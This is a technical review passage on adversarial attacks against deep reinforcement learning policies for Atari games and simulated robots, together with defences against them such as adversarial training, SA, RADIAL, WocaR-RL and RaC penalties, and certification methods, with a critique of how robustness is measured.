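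The agents' low scores under attack may be partly due to a poor choice of attack in training. For the PPO agents, Zhang and colleagues looked for the observation that minimised V(ŝ), although they explain in the same paper that this doesn't correctly reflect the problem. Agents trained against a weak attack could well fail against a strong one. But this doesn't explain why the agents scored so badly when they weren't attacked. On Walker2d, the attack used in training lowered the vanilla policy's score only from 4,620 to 4,589, yet the agents that trained against it learned almost nothing. Unstable training is a better explanation there. Another training procedure might have coped, which is a reason not to generalise too far from these results.

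Later work supports this reading. Wu and Vorobeychik started with a DQN that could already play and trained it under their value-based attack, keeping part of the ordinary training loss. Their loss also pulls the network's estimates for the altered observation towards its estimates for the true state, which serve as the target, as the label does for an image. In Pong, the resulting network scored 20.8 without an attack. At the smallest of three test radii it scored 9.9, where a vanilla DQN scored −21, but it lost almost every point at the other two, 20/255 and 25/255. In Road Runner, it scored 20,160 at a radius of 5/255, where the vanilla network scored 0. In Freeway, it scored 0 at every radius tested.

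They did much better with a curriculum, in which the radius grows in steps of 1/255. Raising the radius alone produced final networks that performed extremely poorly, so they repeated the training up to several times at each radius and continued from the best result. One version of this method kept a perfect average of 21 in Pong at all three test radii. The need to pick the best of several runs is a sign that the training is unstable. The curriculum also had the advantage of starting from a network that penalty-based training had already made robust up to 3/255.

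Some refinements from classification still don't carry over. One method adjusts the attack strength for each image based on how often attacks on that image succeed. Wu and Vorobeychik argue that this makes no sense for policies, because a policy succeeds by earning a high total reward, and individual inputs have no success rate.

Agents trained alongside a learned adversary in 2021 also did better under attack than vanilla agents. More recent training methods likewise differ from the one that failed. *Curriculum-Adapted Robust Reinforcement Learning for UAV Deconfliction in Adversarial Environments* (2025) gradually increases the perturbation radius while training a policy to keep drones apart. *Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding under Observation Attacks* (2026) perturbs only a fraction of the training inputs and penalises abrupt changes in behaviour.

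Even when adversarial training works, the robustness it produces can be closely tied to one attack. In 2026, Schott and colleagues continued training a capable HalfCheetah agent against perturbations of a fixed l_2 length. Each resulting agent was robust at its training length, but the benefit transferred poorly to much larger and much smaller lengths. Transfer to smaller lengths can be poor because the attack always uses the full length and never tests the inside of the ball. A policy's true worst case cannot get worse as the radius shrinks, so if an agent scores lower against a short perturbation than a long one, the lower score is also an upper bound on its worst-case score at the larger radius. Agents trained on random lengths were robust over a wider range. The best results came from adapting the length to the state so that the agent could still earn a set share of the reward it stood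 to lose.

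## Estimating the worst case and training against it

The value under the worst adversary, Ṽ^π, satisfies an exact equation, but nobody can solve it for a large policy. The l_p ball around an Atari observation contains too many possible observations to try one by one. Observations of a simulated robot such as the one-legged Hopper contain only 11 numbers, but these vary continuously, and the return depends on them through a neural network, so a gradient search can stop at a local minimum. Solving the equation also requires the transition probabilities and a value for every true state, but researchers usually have only a simulator that produces sample episodes.

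They therefore approach the worst case from two sides. An attack supplies one particular adversary ν, which cannot do more damage than the worst one. A certificate supplies a number L and a proof that the expected return never falls below it. Together they enclose the performance gap:

V^π(s) − V^{π∘ν}(s) ≤ gap_ε(s) ≤ V^π(s) − L(s)

An attack gives a lower bound on the gap, and a certificate gives an upper bound. Two of the Pong policies that Zhang and colleagues trained in 2020 kept a perfect score of 21 under a ten-step gradient attack, so the lower bound is 0 points for both. One of them had a certificate for every action in the test games, so its upper bound is also 0. The other had no certified actions, so its upper bound is the trivial 42 points, the difference between a perfect win and a total loss.

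### Attack objectives

Many attacks on robot policies use a critic, a network that estimates how good an action or a state is. The critic attack looks for the observation that triggers the action with the lowest estimated value in the true state:

ŝₖ₊₁ = Π[ ŝₖ − α · sign(∇_ŝ Q(s, π(ŝₖ))) ]

This is projected gradient descent on the observation ŝ, with the true state s held fixed. If the critic estimates values badly, the steps don't produce a useful perturbation. PPO trains only an estimate V of a state's value, not a Q-function, so Zhang and colleagues minimised V(ŝ) instead for PPO policies.

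Their maximal action difference (MAD) attack needs no critic. It pushes the action as far as possible from the one the policy would take in the true state. A PPO robot policy draws its command from a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(s) and covariance Σ, and the attack maximises

(μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

over the ball. This is the squared change in the command, measured in units of the policy's own random variation. At ŝ = s the expression is 0 and so is its gradient, which means that ordinary gradient ascent would never leave the starting point. Zhang and colleagues add random noise to each step, a method called stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). The weakness of the MAD attack is that the largest change in a command may not be the most harmful one.

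The Robust Sarsa (RS) attack returns to a critic but trains a new one for the purpose. The attacker runs the frozen policy, records states, actions and rewards, and fits Q to them by minimising

Σ [ r + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]² + λ Σ max over â near a of [ Q(s, â) − Q(s, a) ]²

The first sum is the error in the Bellman equation for the policy under attack (Sarsa is the classical algorithm for estimating Q this way). The second sum penalises a critic whose estimate jumps when the action changes slightly. Without it, the attacker could exploit flaws in the critic, choosing actions with very low estimated values that do little harm in the environment. On Hopper, the attack without the second sum left a vanilla policy with 2,757 points, and the full version left it with 779. On Humanoid, however, the attack was stronger without the penalty, with a score of 716 instead of 1,036.

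Unlike these methods, the learned adversary that Zhang and colleagues introduced in 2021 plans the attack over a whole episode by trial and error. It is a network, trained by reinforcement learning, that proposes a change to the true state, and a projection then moves the result into B(s). A vanilla Ant policy scored 268 points under the RS attack and −872 under the learned adversary. In 2022, Sun and others published another learned attacker, PA-AD, which Liang and colleagues describe as more efficient.

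### Eight per cent or seventy-seven

The choice of attack can decide whether a policy looks robust. In 2020, Zhang and colleagues tested one vanilla PPO policy for Hopper at an l_∞ radius of 0.075, with 50 episodes for each attack:

| Attack | Average score | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3,168 | |
| Random noise | 2,915 | 8% |
| Critic | 1,799 | 43% |
| MAD | 1,505 | 52% |
| RS | 779 | 75% |
| RS and MAD combined | 734 | 77% |

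Someone who tested only random noise could claim that the policy keeps 92% of its score "at ε = 0.075". The combined attack shows that the true worst case is at most 23%, and the learned adversary of 2021 lowered the score of a policy with the same unattacked average to 636, or 20%. (In those later tests, random noise left 2,101 points instead of 2,915, so even a weak attack doesn't give a stable figure.)

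Weak attacks can also rank two policies in the wrong order. The next table compares a vanilla policy for Walker2d, a two-legged robot, with one trained by SA-PPO, a defence explained below:

| Policy | No attack | Critic | Random noise | MAD | RS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vanilla | 4,620 | 4,589 | 4,480 | 4,469 | 914 |
| SA-PPO | 4,487 | 4,572 | 4,475 | 4,343 | 2,168 |

The vanilla policy scores higher in the first four columns, and only the RS attack shows that it is much weaker than the other policy. A paper that claims an improvement based on a critic or MAD attack may therefore be reporting a difference that a stronger attack would reverse.

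### When a failed attack is evidence

A successful attack proves that the policy is vulnerable, because the attacker can show the perturbations that did the damage. A gradient attack may fail because the policy is robust, but it may also fail because the critic is poor, the objective is wrong, or the network's gradients don't point toward damaging perturbations.

Random noise provides a simple check on an attack's strength. An adversary could choose any noise within the ball, so the worst attack must do at least as much harm as random noise. In the 2021 tests by Zhang and colleagues, an SA-PPO Hopper policy scored 3,705 points without an attack, 3,789 under the critic attack, and 2,710 under random noise of the same radius. Because the critic attack did less harm than random noise, its failure to lower the score is not evidence that the policy is robust.

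Another common check is to run the attack for more gradient steps. A 50-step attack on the 2020 Road Runner policy left it with a score of 44,678, compared with 44,732 for a ten-step attack. This makes it less likely that the shorter attack stopped too early. But both attacks follow the same kind of gradient, so both will fail if that gradient is misleading.

An attack that uses different information is a better test. The learned adversary, which does not use the policy's gradients, reduced the SA-PPO Hopper policy's score to 1,076, close to the 1,130 under the RS attack. This agreement is some evidence that the worst-case score is not much lower. On Ant, the learned adversary reduced the score to 2,511 and RS to 3,412, so relying on RS alone would have overestimated the worst-case score by at least 900 points. Even when several attacks agree, only a certificate can rule out a lower score.

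### Bounds propagated through the network

To certify the action of a DQN in state s, one has to show that no observation in the ball lifts another action above the greedy action a*. It is enough to find, for every other action a, an upper bound u_a with

Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ≤ u_a < 0 for all ŝ in B(s)

The simplest way to get such bounds is interval propagation. Each pixel value x starts as an interval from x − ε to x + ε. If the inputs to a linear layer with weights W and offsets b have midpoints m and half-widths r, its outputs have midpoints Wm + b and half-widths |W|r. A ReLU unit then replaces any negative end of an interval with 0 and leaves the other ends unchanged.

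Interval bounds are always valid but can be very loose. Suppose that two hidden units, h₁ and h₂, both compute ReLU(x), and that the score for "up" exceeds the score for "down" by h₁ − h₂ + 0.1. The units are always equal, so the difference in scores is always 0.1 and no perturbation can flip the action. If x lies between 0.4 and 0.6, interval propagation gives each unit the range 0.4 to 0.6 but treats them as independent. The resulting bounds on the difference are −0.1 and 0.3, and because the lower bound is negative, they cannot certify the action.

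Linear relaxations keep track of such connections by expressing the bounds in terms of the inputs. Where a ReLU's input z can range from l < 0 to u > 0, they enclose its output between straight lines, with

ReLU(z) ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

as the upper one. In the example, both units equal x throughout the range, so the two terms cancel and the bound is exactly 0.1. The tightest relaxations can be orders of magnitude slower than an ordinary pass through the network. Zhang and colleagues used a cheaper mixture of intervals and linear bounds that costs only a few passes.

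They certified the following shares of actions at an l_∞ radius of 1/255, for DQNs whose training had included the relaxation:

| Game | Score, no attack | Score, 50-step attack | Actions certified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | 21.0 | 21.0 | 100% |
| Freeway | 30.0 | 30.0 | 100% |
| Bank Heist | 1,235.4 | 1,234.6 | 98.4% |
| Road Runner | 44,638 | 44,678 | 47.5% |

The share was 0% in all four games for vanilla DQNs and for those trained against gradient attacks. This result reflects the bounds as much as the policies, because a network not trained to have tight bounds usually has very loose ones.

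A high share of certified actions does not certify the return. Certifying the return requires following the game through every possible action at each step that lacks a certificate. With n such steps and m possible actions at each, there are mⁿ games to run. At Bank Heist's certification rate, a game of 1,000 steps would have 16 steps without a certificate, and two possible actions at each would give 65,536 games, or more if the new states also lack certificates. At Road Runner's rate, the number of games would have 159 digits. Even the Pong result covers only the starting conditions tested, because the game starts at random and nobody can run every possible start.

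For robots, the same method bounds how far the command can move. Bounding the return would also require knowing how the simulator and the reward respond to a slightly different command, which Zhang and colleagues leave open.

An agent can also use the bounds while it plays. *Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) describes a 2020 method, CARRL, that puts the ball around the observed state and picks the action with the highest guaranteed value. If "up" might be worth anything from 4 to 9 and "down" from 6 to 7, the agent goes down. This produces a more cautious policy rather than certifying the original one.

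### Guarantees for smoothed policies

A second group of certificates applies to policies that deliberately add Gaussian noise to what they observe:

π̃(s) = π(s + Δ), with Δ drawn from N(0, σ²I)

Averaging over the noise limits how fast the policy's expected behaviour can change. Let q be the average, over the noise, of any quantity between 0 and 1, and let Φ be the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. Shifting the observation by an l_2 distance ρ then changes Φ⁻¹(q) by at most ρ/σ. CROP, a 2022 method, applies this idea to Q-values. If q₁ and q₂ are the smoothed values of the best two actions, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, no shift shorter than

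ρ = (σ/2) · [ Φ⁻¹(q₁) − Φ⁻¹(q₂) ]

can change the action. With values of 0.7 and 0.6 and noise of σ = 0.1 per pixel, ρ is about 0.014. A uniform shift of one grey level across four Atari frames has an l_2 length of 0.66, so this guarantee would fall short of the usual l_∞ ball by a factor of almost 50.

Smoothing can certify the return too. Kumar and others showed in 2021 that an adversary with a total l_2 budget B for the whole episode can do no more, in the worst case, than one that spends it all on a single coordinate at the first step. If the smoothed policy reaches a given score with probability p when nobody attacks, then under attack it still does so with a probability of at least

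Φ( Φ⁻¹(p) − B/σ )

For p = 0.99, this gives 0.91 when B = σ and 0.63 when B = 2σ. The formula doesn't include the number of steps, but the total budget of an adversary who acts at every step grows with it. An adversary who can move all 11 of Hopper's readings by 0.075 at each of 1,000 steps has a total l_2 budget of 0.075 × √11,000, or about 7.9. Because the readings are normalised, even B = σ would require noise several times larger than their ordinary variation, and a robot seems unlikely to walk with that much noise. These guarantees suit an adversary with a small total budget much better than one with a fresh budget at every step.

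The 2026 paper on risk-sensitive reinforcement learning extends such guarantees beyond the average return. Its measure is

U = (1/β) · log E[ exp(βR) ], with β < 0

where R is the return. For small β this is roughly the mean plus β/2 times the variance, so unpredictable returns count against a policy. With β = −0.01, a policy that always earns 100 has U = 100, while one that earns 0 or 200 with equal probability has U = 56.6. The adversary again has one budget for the episode, in any l_p norm with finite p, which excludes l_∞.

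To get a lower bound on U, the method minimizes over a larger set of distributions that includes every observation distribution the adversary can produce. The set is defined by a limit on a φ-divergence (a measure of how much two distributions differ). Finding this minimum is a convex problem, and the result cannot exceed the true minimum, so the guarantee stays valid. Because U never exceeds the mean when β is negative, this bound also holds for the expected return. In the paper's experiments, policies trained to avoid risk generally had higher certified bounds, especially at large budgets. Past a certain point, more risk aversion made the policies too cautious and the bounds fell.

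### Penalties on sensitivity

Training on attacked episodes had failed in 2020, so Zhang and colleagues let the agent act on true observations and added a penalty to its ordinary training loss. The penalty measures how much the policy could change as the observation varies within the l_p-norm ball. It makes the agent less sensitive to changes in its input without training it on episodes ruined by an attack.

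For a DQN the method is called SA-DQN, and its penalty is

Σ_s max{ max over ŝ in B(s) and a ≠ a* of [ Q(ŝ, a) − Q(ŝ, a*) ], −c }

The inner maximum shows how close the best rival comes to the greedy action anywhere in the ball. Training lowers it until the greedy action leads by at least c, a small positive constant, and then the penalty stops pushing. For PPO, the SA-PPO penalty is

½ Σ_s max over ŝ in B(s) of (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (μ(ŝ) − μ(s))

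The SA-PPO penalty is based on the inequality that bounds the performance gap by the distance between action distributions. The MAD attack maximises this same penalty, up to the factor ½, so it is unsurprising that one SA-PPO Hopper policy still scored 3,443 under MAD. The same policy scored 1,224 under the strongest attack.

Both penalties contain a maximum that training has to approximate. A gradient method or SGLD finds an observation that may not be the worst, so the true maximum can be higher. A convex relaxation gives an upper bound, so lowering the bound also limits the true maximum. In Freeway, the gradient version fell from 33.9 to 23.7 under a ten-step attack, while the version with the relaxation stayed at 30.0. For robots the relaxation was no advantage under attack. Each cell below gives the unattacked score and then the lowest score under five attacks:

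| Robot | Vanilla PPO | SA-PPO with SGLD | SA-PPO with relaxation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3,168 / 734 | 3,523 / 1,403 | 3,704 / 1,224 |
| Walker2d | 4,620 / 914 | 4,912 / 2,468 | 4,487 / 2,076 |
| Humanoid | 5,271 / 884 | 6,624 / 6,074 | 6,401 / 4,690 |

Training varies a lot from run to run, so Zhang and colleagues repeated it at least 15 times for each robot. Most of the SA-PPO agents did better under attack than the vanilla ones.

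A stronger penalty is not always better. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues raised its weight on Hopper until the unattacked score fell to 1,436, and the policy still did worse under attack than agents trained alongside a learned adversary. The penalty makes the network react less to small changes in its input, but it does not correct a policy that fails after small errors. Zhang and colleagues got their best results by combining the penalty with a learned adversary and a network with memory. The lowest scores under attack were 1,772 on Hopper, 3,239 on Walker2d, 3,765 on Ant and 4,806 on HalfCheetah, far above those of the vanilla policies.

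### Penalties that take value into account

SA-PPO treats a harmless change of action like a disastrous one. RADIAL, which Oikarinen and others introduced in 2021, weights the change by its effect. PPO normally adjusts the probability of each action according to its advantage A. RADIAL uses the same loss but substitutes a pessimistic probability:

L = −E[ min( ρ·A, clip(ρ, 1 − h, 1 + h)·A ) ], with ρ = π^wc(a|s) / π_old(a|s)

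Here π_old is the policy before the update, and h limits how much a single update can gain. A relaxation of the network gives the lowest and highest probability the policy could assign to the action for observations inside the ball. π^wc is the lowest probability when the action is good (positive A) and the highest when it is bad (negative A). For example, if the probability can range from 0.5 to 0.8, RADIAL uses 0.5 for a good action and 0.8 for a bad one. It computes these limits separately for each action, so there may be no single observation that produces all of them.

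RADIAL looks at the harm done by one action, using values that assume no further attack. WocaR-RL, the 2022 method by Liang and colleagues, estimates the long-term value under attack. Let A_adv(s) be the set of actions that some observation in B(s) would make the policy choose. A second critic, Q_wc, learns to satisfy

Q_wc(s, a) = E[ r + γ · min over a′ in A_adv(s′) of Q_wc(s′, a′) ]

This replaces the search over observations with a search over actions, of which there are far fewer in an Atari game. A relaxation of the network supplies the set, and the critic learns from the episodes that ordinary training has already collected, so no attacker has to play. The policy then receives an extra loss,

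−(1/N) Σ_t Σ_a π(a|s_t) · Q_wc(s_t, a)

which favours actions that remain good under attack. The method also includes a penalty on the policy's sensitivity, with more weight on states where the decision matters most.

If the relaxation is loose, the set contains actions that no observation can trigger, and the estimated value is too low, sometimes by a large margin. In the three-state game on a line with ε = 1, the adversary can cause either action in S1 and S2 but only "stay" in S3, and the equation gives the correct worst-case values of 0, 99 and 100. If a loose bound wrongly adds "leave" to the set for S3, all three values become 0. If the equation is solved exactly, an estimate from a loose relaxation is still a valid lower bound on the return. A trained critic only approximates the solution, so the learned Q_wc can guide training but is not a guaranteed lower bound.

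Liang and colleagues compared WocaR-RL with an agent trained alongside the PA-AD attacker. On the Walker robot, the WocaR-RL agent received 20% more reward under the strongest attack, with about half the training samples and half the running time. It lowered its body, while the other agent had learned to hop on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect is a sign of overfitting to its particular attacker.

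### Three penalties and one gap

These methods started from different ideas, but practitioners had noticed that RADIAL and WocaR-RL both work better with the SA penalty added. Andam and colleagues try to explain this by deriving each method from an upper bound on the performance gap. The bounds for SA and RADIAL are those discussed earlier. D is again the average distance between the policy's action probabilities with and without the worst attack, and C is 2 · max|R| / (1 − γ)². All averages are over the states that the unattacked policy visits.

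| Method | Upper bound on the gap |
|---|---|
| SA | C · D |
| RADIAL | −E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with a from the attacked policy, + 2γ · max\|A\| · D / (1 − γ)² |
| WocaR-RL | −E[A_wc(s, a)] / (1 − γ), with a from the unattacked policy, + 2C · D |

A_wc is the advantage computed from values under attack. The SA penalty reduces the distance D, which appears in every row. Andam and colleagues take this to be why the combinations work.

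For RADIAL the argument makes sense, because a method that reduces only the first term leaves the second uncontrolled.

The WocaR-RL row adds nothing to the SA row. By Kakade and Langford's identity, its first term is exactly minus the gap, so lowering that term would mean widening the gap. The bound is therefore that the gap is at most 2C · D minus the gap, which rearranges to the SA row's bound of C · D. A different theorem in the same paper gives the method better support. It compares the worst-case return before and after one update, using the worst-case advantages of the old policy. Under this theorem, favouring actions with high values under attack raises the guaranteed improvement, while a large D reduces it.

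Andam and colleagues also use their bounds to set the weight of the penalty automatically. They choose a tolerance, such as 20% of the current return, and adjust the weight λ after each batch of episodes:

λ ← max{ 0, λ + ν · (bound − tolerance) }

where ν is now a learning rate. The weight grows while the bound exceeds the tolerance and shrinks otherwise. They call the resulting methods RaC, for "robustness as a constraint". The bounds are so loose that the condition is extremely strict. With γ = 0.99, the return is at most 100 · max|R|, so a tolerance of 20% is at most 20 · max|R|. The SA bound is 20,000 · max|R| · D, and to meet the tolerance D has to be 0.001 or less.

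### What 2,328 attackers found

To test the methods, Andam and colleagues ran 2,328 attackers against each one on each of three robots: 432 of the RS type, 600 learned adversaries like those of 2021, and 1,296 of the PA-AD type. Earlier studies had used between 30 and 216. Every attacker played 1,000 episodes. The scores are interquartile means, which average the middle half of the episodes, first without an attack and then under the most damaging of the three types:

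| Method | HalfCheetah, ε = 0.15 | Hopper, ε = 0.075 | Walker2d, ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA | 4,903 / 3,796 | 3,555 / 1,129 | 6,129 / 401 |
| RADIAL | 4,054 / 4,028 | 3,487 / 859 | 3,114 / 543 |
| RADIAL + SA | 5,272 / 4,614 | 2,877 / 1,054 | 4,588 / 3,977 |
| WocaR-RL | 5,666 / −89 | 3,317 / 596 | 6,403 / 185 |
| WocaR-RL + SA | 4,786 / 4,397 | 3,147 / 1,151 | 4,800 / 4,444 |
| RaC with the SA bound | 4,983 / 4,802 | 2,276 / 1,074 | 5,763 / 3,866 |
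| RaC with the RADIAL bound | 5,903 / 3,728 | 2,617 / 1,487 | 5,585 / 4,644 |

Adding the SA penalty raised the attacked scores of RADIAL and WocaR-RL on every robot, in some cases by thousands of points. The very low scores for WocaR-RL alone don't refute the 2022 results. Liang and colleagues' full method has its own sensitivity penalty, so the row with SA is the closer match to it.

The scores in the table somewhat overstate how well all the methods typically perform. Andam and colleagues trained many agents per method, discarded those that did badly against 40 attackers, ran the full test on the rest, and reported the best agent. In 2021, Zhang and colleagues had instead reported the median of 21 agents. The best agent shows what a method can achieve, but someone who trains a single agent should expect a lower score. Scores also vary widely between episodes. On Walker2d, the standard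 deviation for RaC with the RADIAL bound was between 1,333 and 2,002, depending on the attack.

RaC's tolerance did not work as a limit on the loss. The Hopper agent with the RADIAL bound trained with a tolerance of 20% but lost 43% of its score under the strongest attack. Across the two RaC methods in the table and the three robots, the loss exceeded the tolerance in five of six cases. The comparison is rough because the tolerance applies to the discounted return and the scores are undiscounted. The theory doesn't guarantee the limit either, because Andam and colleagues drop some terms of the bounds in practice and estimate the largest reward and advantage from samples.

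No type of attacker was the strongest in every case. There were 24 combinations of method and robot, counting an eighth method that the table omits, a RaC variant based on WocaR-RL. RS, the oldest of the three types, did the most damage in 13 combinations, the learned adversaries of 2021 in eight and PA-AD in three. The margin was often small, but leaving out one type of attacker could make a method look much more robust than it was. For example, the RaC variant kept 2,667 points on Walker2d under RS but only 1,603 under PA-AD.

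Progress since 2021 has varied by robot. The best score under attack rose from 3,239 to 4,644 on Walker2d, although the 2021 figure is for a median agent, and stayed at about 4,800 on HalfCheetah. On Hopper, the best score in 2026 was 1,487, lower than the 1,772 reached in 2021 by an agent with memory that faced fewer attackers. A Hopper policy at this radius still loses around half its score or more under the strongest known attacks, whatever the defence.

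Training one of these policies takes two to three hours, but testing one method on one robot took 1,382 CPU-hours because each policy needs newly trained attackers. All the policies were small networks with two layers of 64 units and no memory, so the scores may not carry over to agents that keep an internal state, such as the Dreamer agents that Zhang, Tan and colleagues attacked in 2026.

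## What bounded perturbations show about adversarially trained policies

A score under attack measures how much a defended policy still loses, but not which changes to the observation cause the loss. Minimal perturbations help identify those changes, because each one is in a direction where the policy's action is easy to change. In 2021, Korkmaz used them to compare vanilla and adversarially trained Atari policies, and concluded that adversarial training removes some sensitivities and creates others.

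### Minimal perturbations as sums of waves

The vanilla policies were double DQNs (DDQN), which use one network to choose the next action and another to evaluate it. The adversarially trained policies used SA-DDQN, which adds Zhang and colleagues' penalty on action flips to the same algorithm. Korkmaz ran Carlini and Wagner's search on both, requiring each perturbation to change the greedy action while staying below 1/255 in l_∞. Korkmaz then took the Fourier transform of each perturbation in Road Runner, Bank Heist and Freeway.

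A Fourier transform rewrites a picture as a sum of waves. For a perturbation η of 84 by 84 pixels, the coefficient of the wave with u cycles down the picture and v cycles across it is

η̂(u, v) = Σ over x, y of η(x, y) · exp(−2πi(ux + vy)/84)

Low frequencies describe broad, gradual changes and high frequencies describe fine detail. If every pixel gets brighter by 1/255, all the perturbation's energy is at frequency 0. If neighbouring pixels change by 1/255 in opposite directions, in a chessboard pattern, all the energy is at the highest frequency, 42 cycles. These two perturbations have the same l_1, l_2 and l_∞ norms, so a perturbation's frequency can't be inferred from its norm.

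Korkmaz's measure E(f) adds up the energy of all waves whose larger frequency is f:

E(f) = Σ over u, v with max(|u|, |v|) = f of |η̂(u, v)|²

Averaged over the perturbations, E(f) lay at lower frequencies for the adversarially trained policies than for the vanilla ones in all three games.

The difference in shape between the two kinds of policy is the informative part of these curves. There are 8f waves at each f from 1 to 41, so even pure random noise gives a rising curve, with about half its energy at f = 30 or above. The sum of E(f) over all f is also proportional to the squared l_2 length of the perturbation, so long perturbations count for more in the average.

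Korkmaz infers that adversarially trained policies may be more sensitive to low-frequency perturbations, but the spectra alone don't establish this. In a linear network, the minimal l_2 perturbation points along the gradient of the gap between two actions' Q-values. Suppose that in a vanilla policy this gap changes by 1 for each unit of a low-frequency pattern and by 3 for each unit of a high-frequency one, and that adversarial training reduces these figures to 0.5 and 0.3. The low-frequency share of the minimal perturbation's energy then rises from 10% to 74%, even though the policy has become half as sensitive to the low-frequency pattern. A direct test would restrict the search to low frequencies and compare the size of the smallest perturbation that changes each policy's action.

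The l_∞ limit also affects which states enter the average. If a defended policy has few flips below 1/255, its curve is an average over an unusual minority of states. Korkmaz doesn't report how often the search succeeded.

The result has a precedent in image classification. According to *A Fourier Perspective on Model Robustness in Computer Vision* (2019), adversarial perturbations for an ordinary classifier contain more high-frequency energy than natural images do, while those for an adversarially trained classifier resemble natural images. *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus* (2022) reports mainly low-frequency perturbations for an adversarially trained network on CIFAR-10. These findings make the shift in policies more believable. According to the 2019 paper, removing high frequencies from the input does not make a classifier robust, because an adversary who searches the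 low frequencies should find errors there too.

### The dispute over the certified radius

Korkmaz also reports that Carlini and Wagner's method overcame SA-DQN's certified defence at the radius for which it was certified. No attack within that radius can flip an action that has a sound certificate, but an attack may succeed in states without one. The result would be serious if it meant that certified actions were flipped.

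For the version of SA-DQN trained with a convex relaxation, Zhang and colleagues certified 47.5% of actions in Road Runner, 98.4% in Bank Heist and 100% in Freeway. The two claims are easy to reconcile in Road Runner, where more than half of the actions had no certificate. In Bank Heist, an attack could still change some of the remaining 1.6% of actions, but those changes probably lower the score only slightly. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* (2021) lists an average score of 1,237 for SA-DQN without an attack and between 1,233 and 1,237 under six attack methods at the same radius.

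Freeway is the difficult case. If Korkmaz had attacked that same network on the same frames, a flip below 1/255 would contradict a certificate. There are several ways for both reports to be true:

- The attacked policy may have used the other version of SA-DQN, whose training finds perturbations by gradient steps. Zhang and colleagues could not certify any of its actions in any of the four games. Korkmaz doesn't state which version the experiments used.
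- Korkmaz trained the policies for the study, and a certification rate belongs to a trained network, not to an algorithm. For *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Q-learning with Bellman Infinity-error* (2024), other researchers retrained the convex version and certified 81.9% of its actions in Road Runner, far more than the 47.5% of 2020. In Freeway they again certified 100%.
- The inputs may have differed. *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* points out that SA-DQN's original set-up uses a single frame where most Atari work stacks four.
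- Even a rate of 100% covers only the frames that came up in the test games.

The first explanation seems the simplest. *CROP* (2021), which certifies noise-averaged policies, provides independent evidence that the choice of version matters, since the convex version was more certifiably robust than the gradient version in Freeway.

So the two claims are compatible if "overcome" means finding flips in states without a certificate. Showing that the certificates themselves are wrong would require a frame with both a certificate and a flip, and Korkmaz presents none. Checking for such a frame is easy, and finding one would point to a bug in the bound or the attack, or to a mismatch in pixel scale.

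The guarantee applies only within the certified radius. When Wu and Vorobeychik attacked the convex version in Bank Heist with 30 gradient steps, it still scored 1,155.5 points at a perturbation size of 5/255, well beyond that radius, but only 114 at 10/255 and 24.5 at 15/255.

### KMAP and HMAP: removing one pixel at a time

The second half of Korkmaz's study looks for the pixels on which a policy depends. Write Z_ij(s) for the observation s with pixel (i, j) set to zero. The first map, KMAP, records

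K(i, j) = Q(s, a*) − Q(s, a′), where a′ is the greedy action in Z_ij(s)

If removing the pixel leaves the greedy action unchanged, K is 0. If the action flips, K is the loss according to the network's own estimates for the true state. The second map, HMAP, turns Q-values into probabilities with a softmax and takes the cross-entropy between the original and altered distributions:

H(i, j) = −Σ over a of π(s, a) · log π(Z_ij(s), a)

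Neither map limits changes to a perturbation ball. Setting a white pixel to zero changes it by 255 grey levels, far outside an l_∞ ball of radius one grey level. Setting a black pixel to zero changes nothing, so the test misses any sensitivity the policy has to that pixel. The test also changes a single pixel by a fixed rule, whereas an adversary in an l_∞ ball can change all the pixels together and choose the worst combination.

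The two notions can therefore rank states in opposite orders. In the earlier linear example, the greedy action leads by 0.5 and every pixel has a gradient of 0.02. Removing one white pixel reduces the lead to 0.48, so KMAP is 0 everywhere, yet the adversary can produce a tie by moving every pixel by less than one grey level. In the other example, a single pixel has a gradient of 2. Removing that pixel when it is white flips the action, but no change of one grey level can flip it.

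To compare the maps, Korkmaz divides the l_1 norm of each map by its l_2 norm. If k pixels have the same nonzero value and the rest are 0, this ratio is √k, so its square gives an equivalent number of pixels. For an 84 by 84 map, the ratio cannot exceed 84. The last two columns below are the squares of the reported ratios.

| Game | KMAP ratio, vanilla | KMAP ratio, adversarially trained | Equivalent pixels, vanilla | Equivalent pixels, adversarially trained |
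|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freeway | 53.7 | 20.5 | 2,887 | 419 |
| Bank Heist | 38.4 | 4.9 | 1,475 | 24 |
| Road Runner | 33.1 | 11.3 | 1,099 | 128 |
| Pong | 49.8 | 1.95 | 2,480 | 4 |

The adversarially trained policies depend on far fewer pixels in all four games. This difference is in the pattern of the sensitivity, not its strength, since dividing every entry of a map by 1,000 would leave the ratio unchanged.

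Korkmaz also summarizes the map by the entropy of its softmax, which is at most ln 7,056 = 8.86, the value for a constant map. Adversarial training lowers this entropy in all four games too, from 8.83 to 0.08 in Freeway but only from 8.86 to 8.57 in Pong, where the ratio drops most. This discrepancy arises because the softmax flattens a map whose values are small and exaggerates differences between large ones, so the entropy depends on the scale of the Q-values. Because the published algorithm adds K over states without averaging, the entropy also depends on how many states one records.

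HMAP's ratios barely differ between the two kinds of training. They range from 83.92 to 84.00, almost the maximum. The formula suggests a reason. A cross-entropy equals the entropy of π(s, ·) plus the divergence between the two distributions. The entropy of π(s, ·) is the same for every pixel, so the map is almost constant when that term dominates. Taking a softmax of the map removes the constant term and leaves only the effect of the missing pixel, because adding the same amount to every entry doesn't change a softmax. With adversarial training, the entropy of the softmax falls from 8.86 to 0.57 in Freeway and from 8.86 to 0.54 in Bank Heist, but it barely changes in Road Runner and Pong. Korkmaz also finds KMAP the better measure, because HMAP registers changes in the probabilities that need not change the action.

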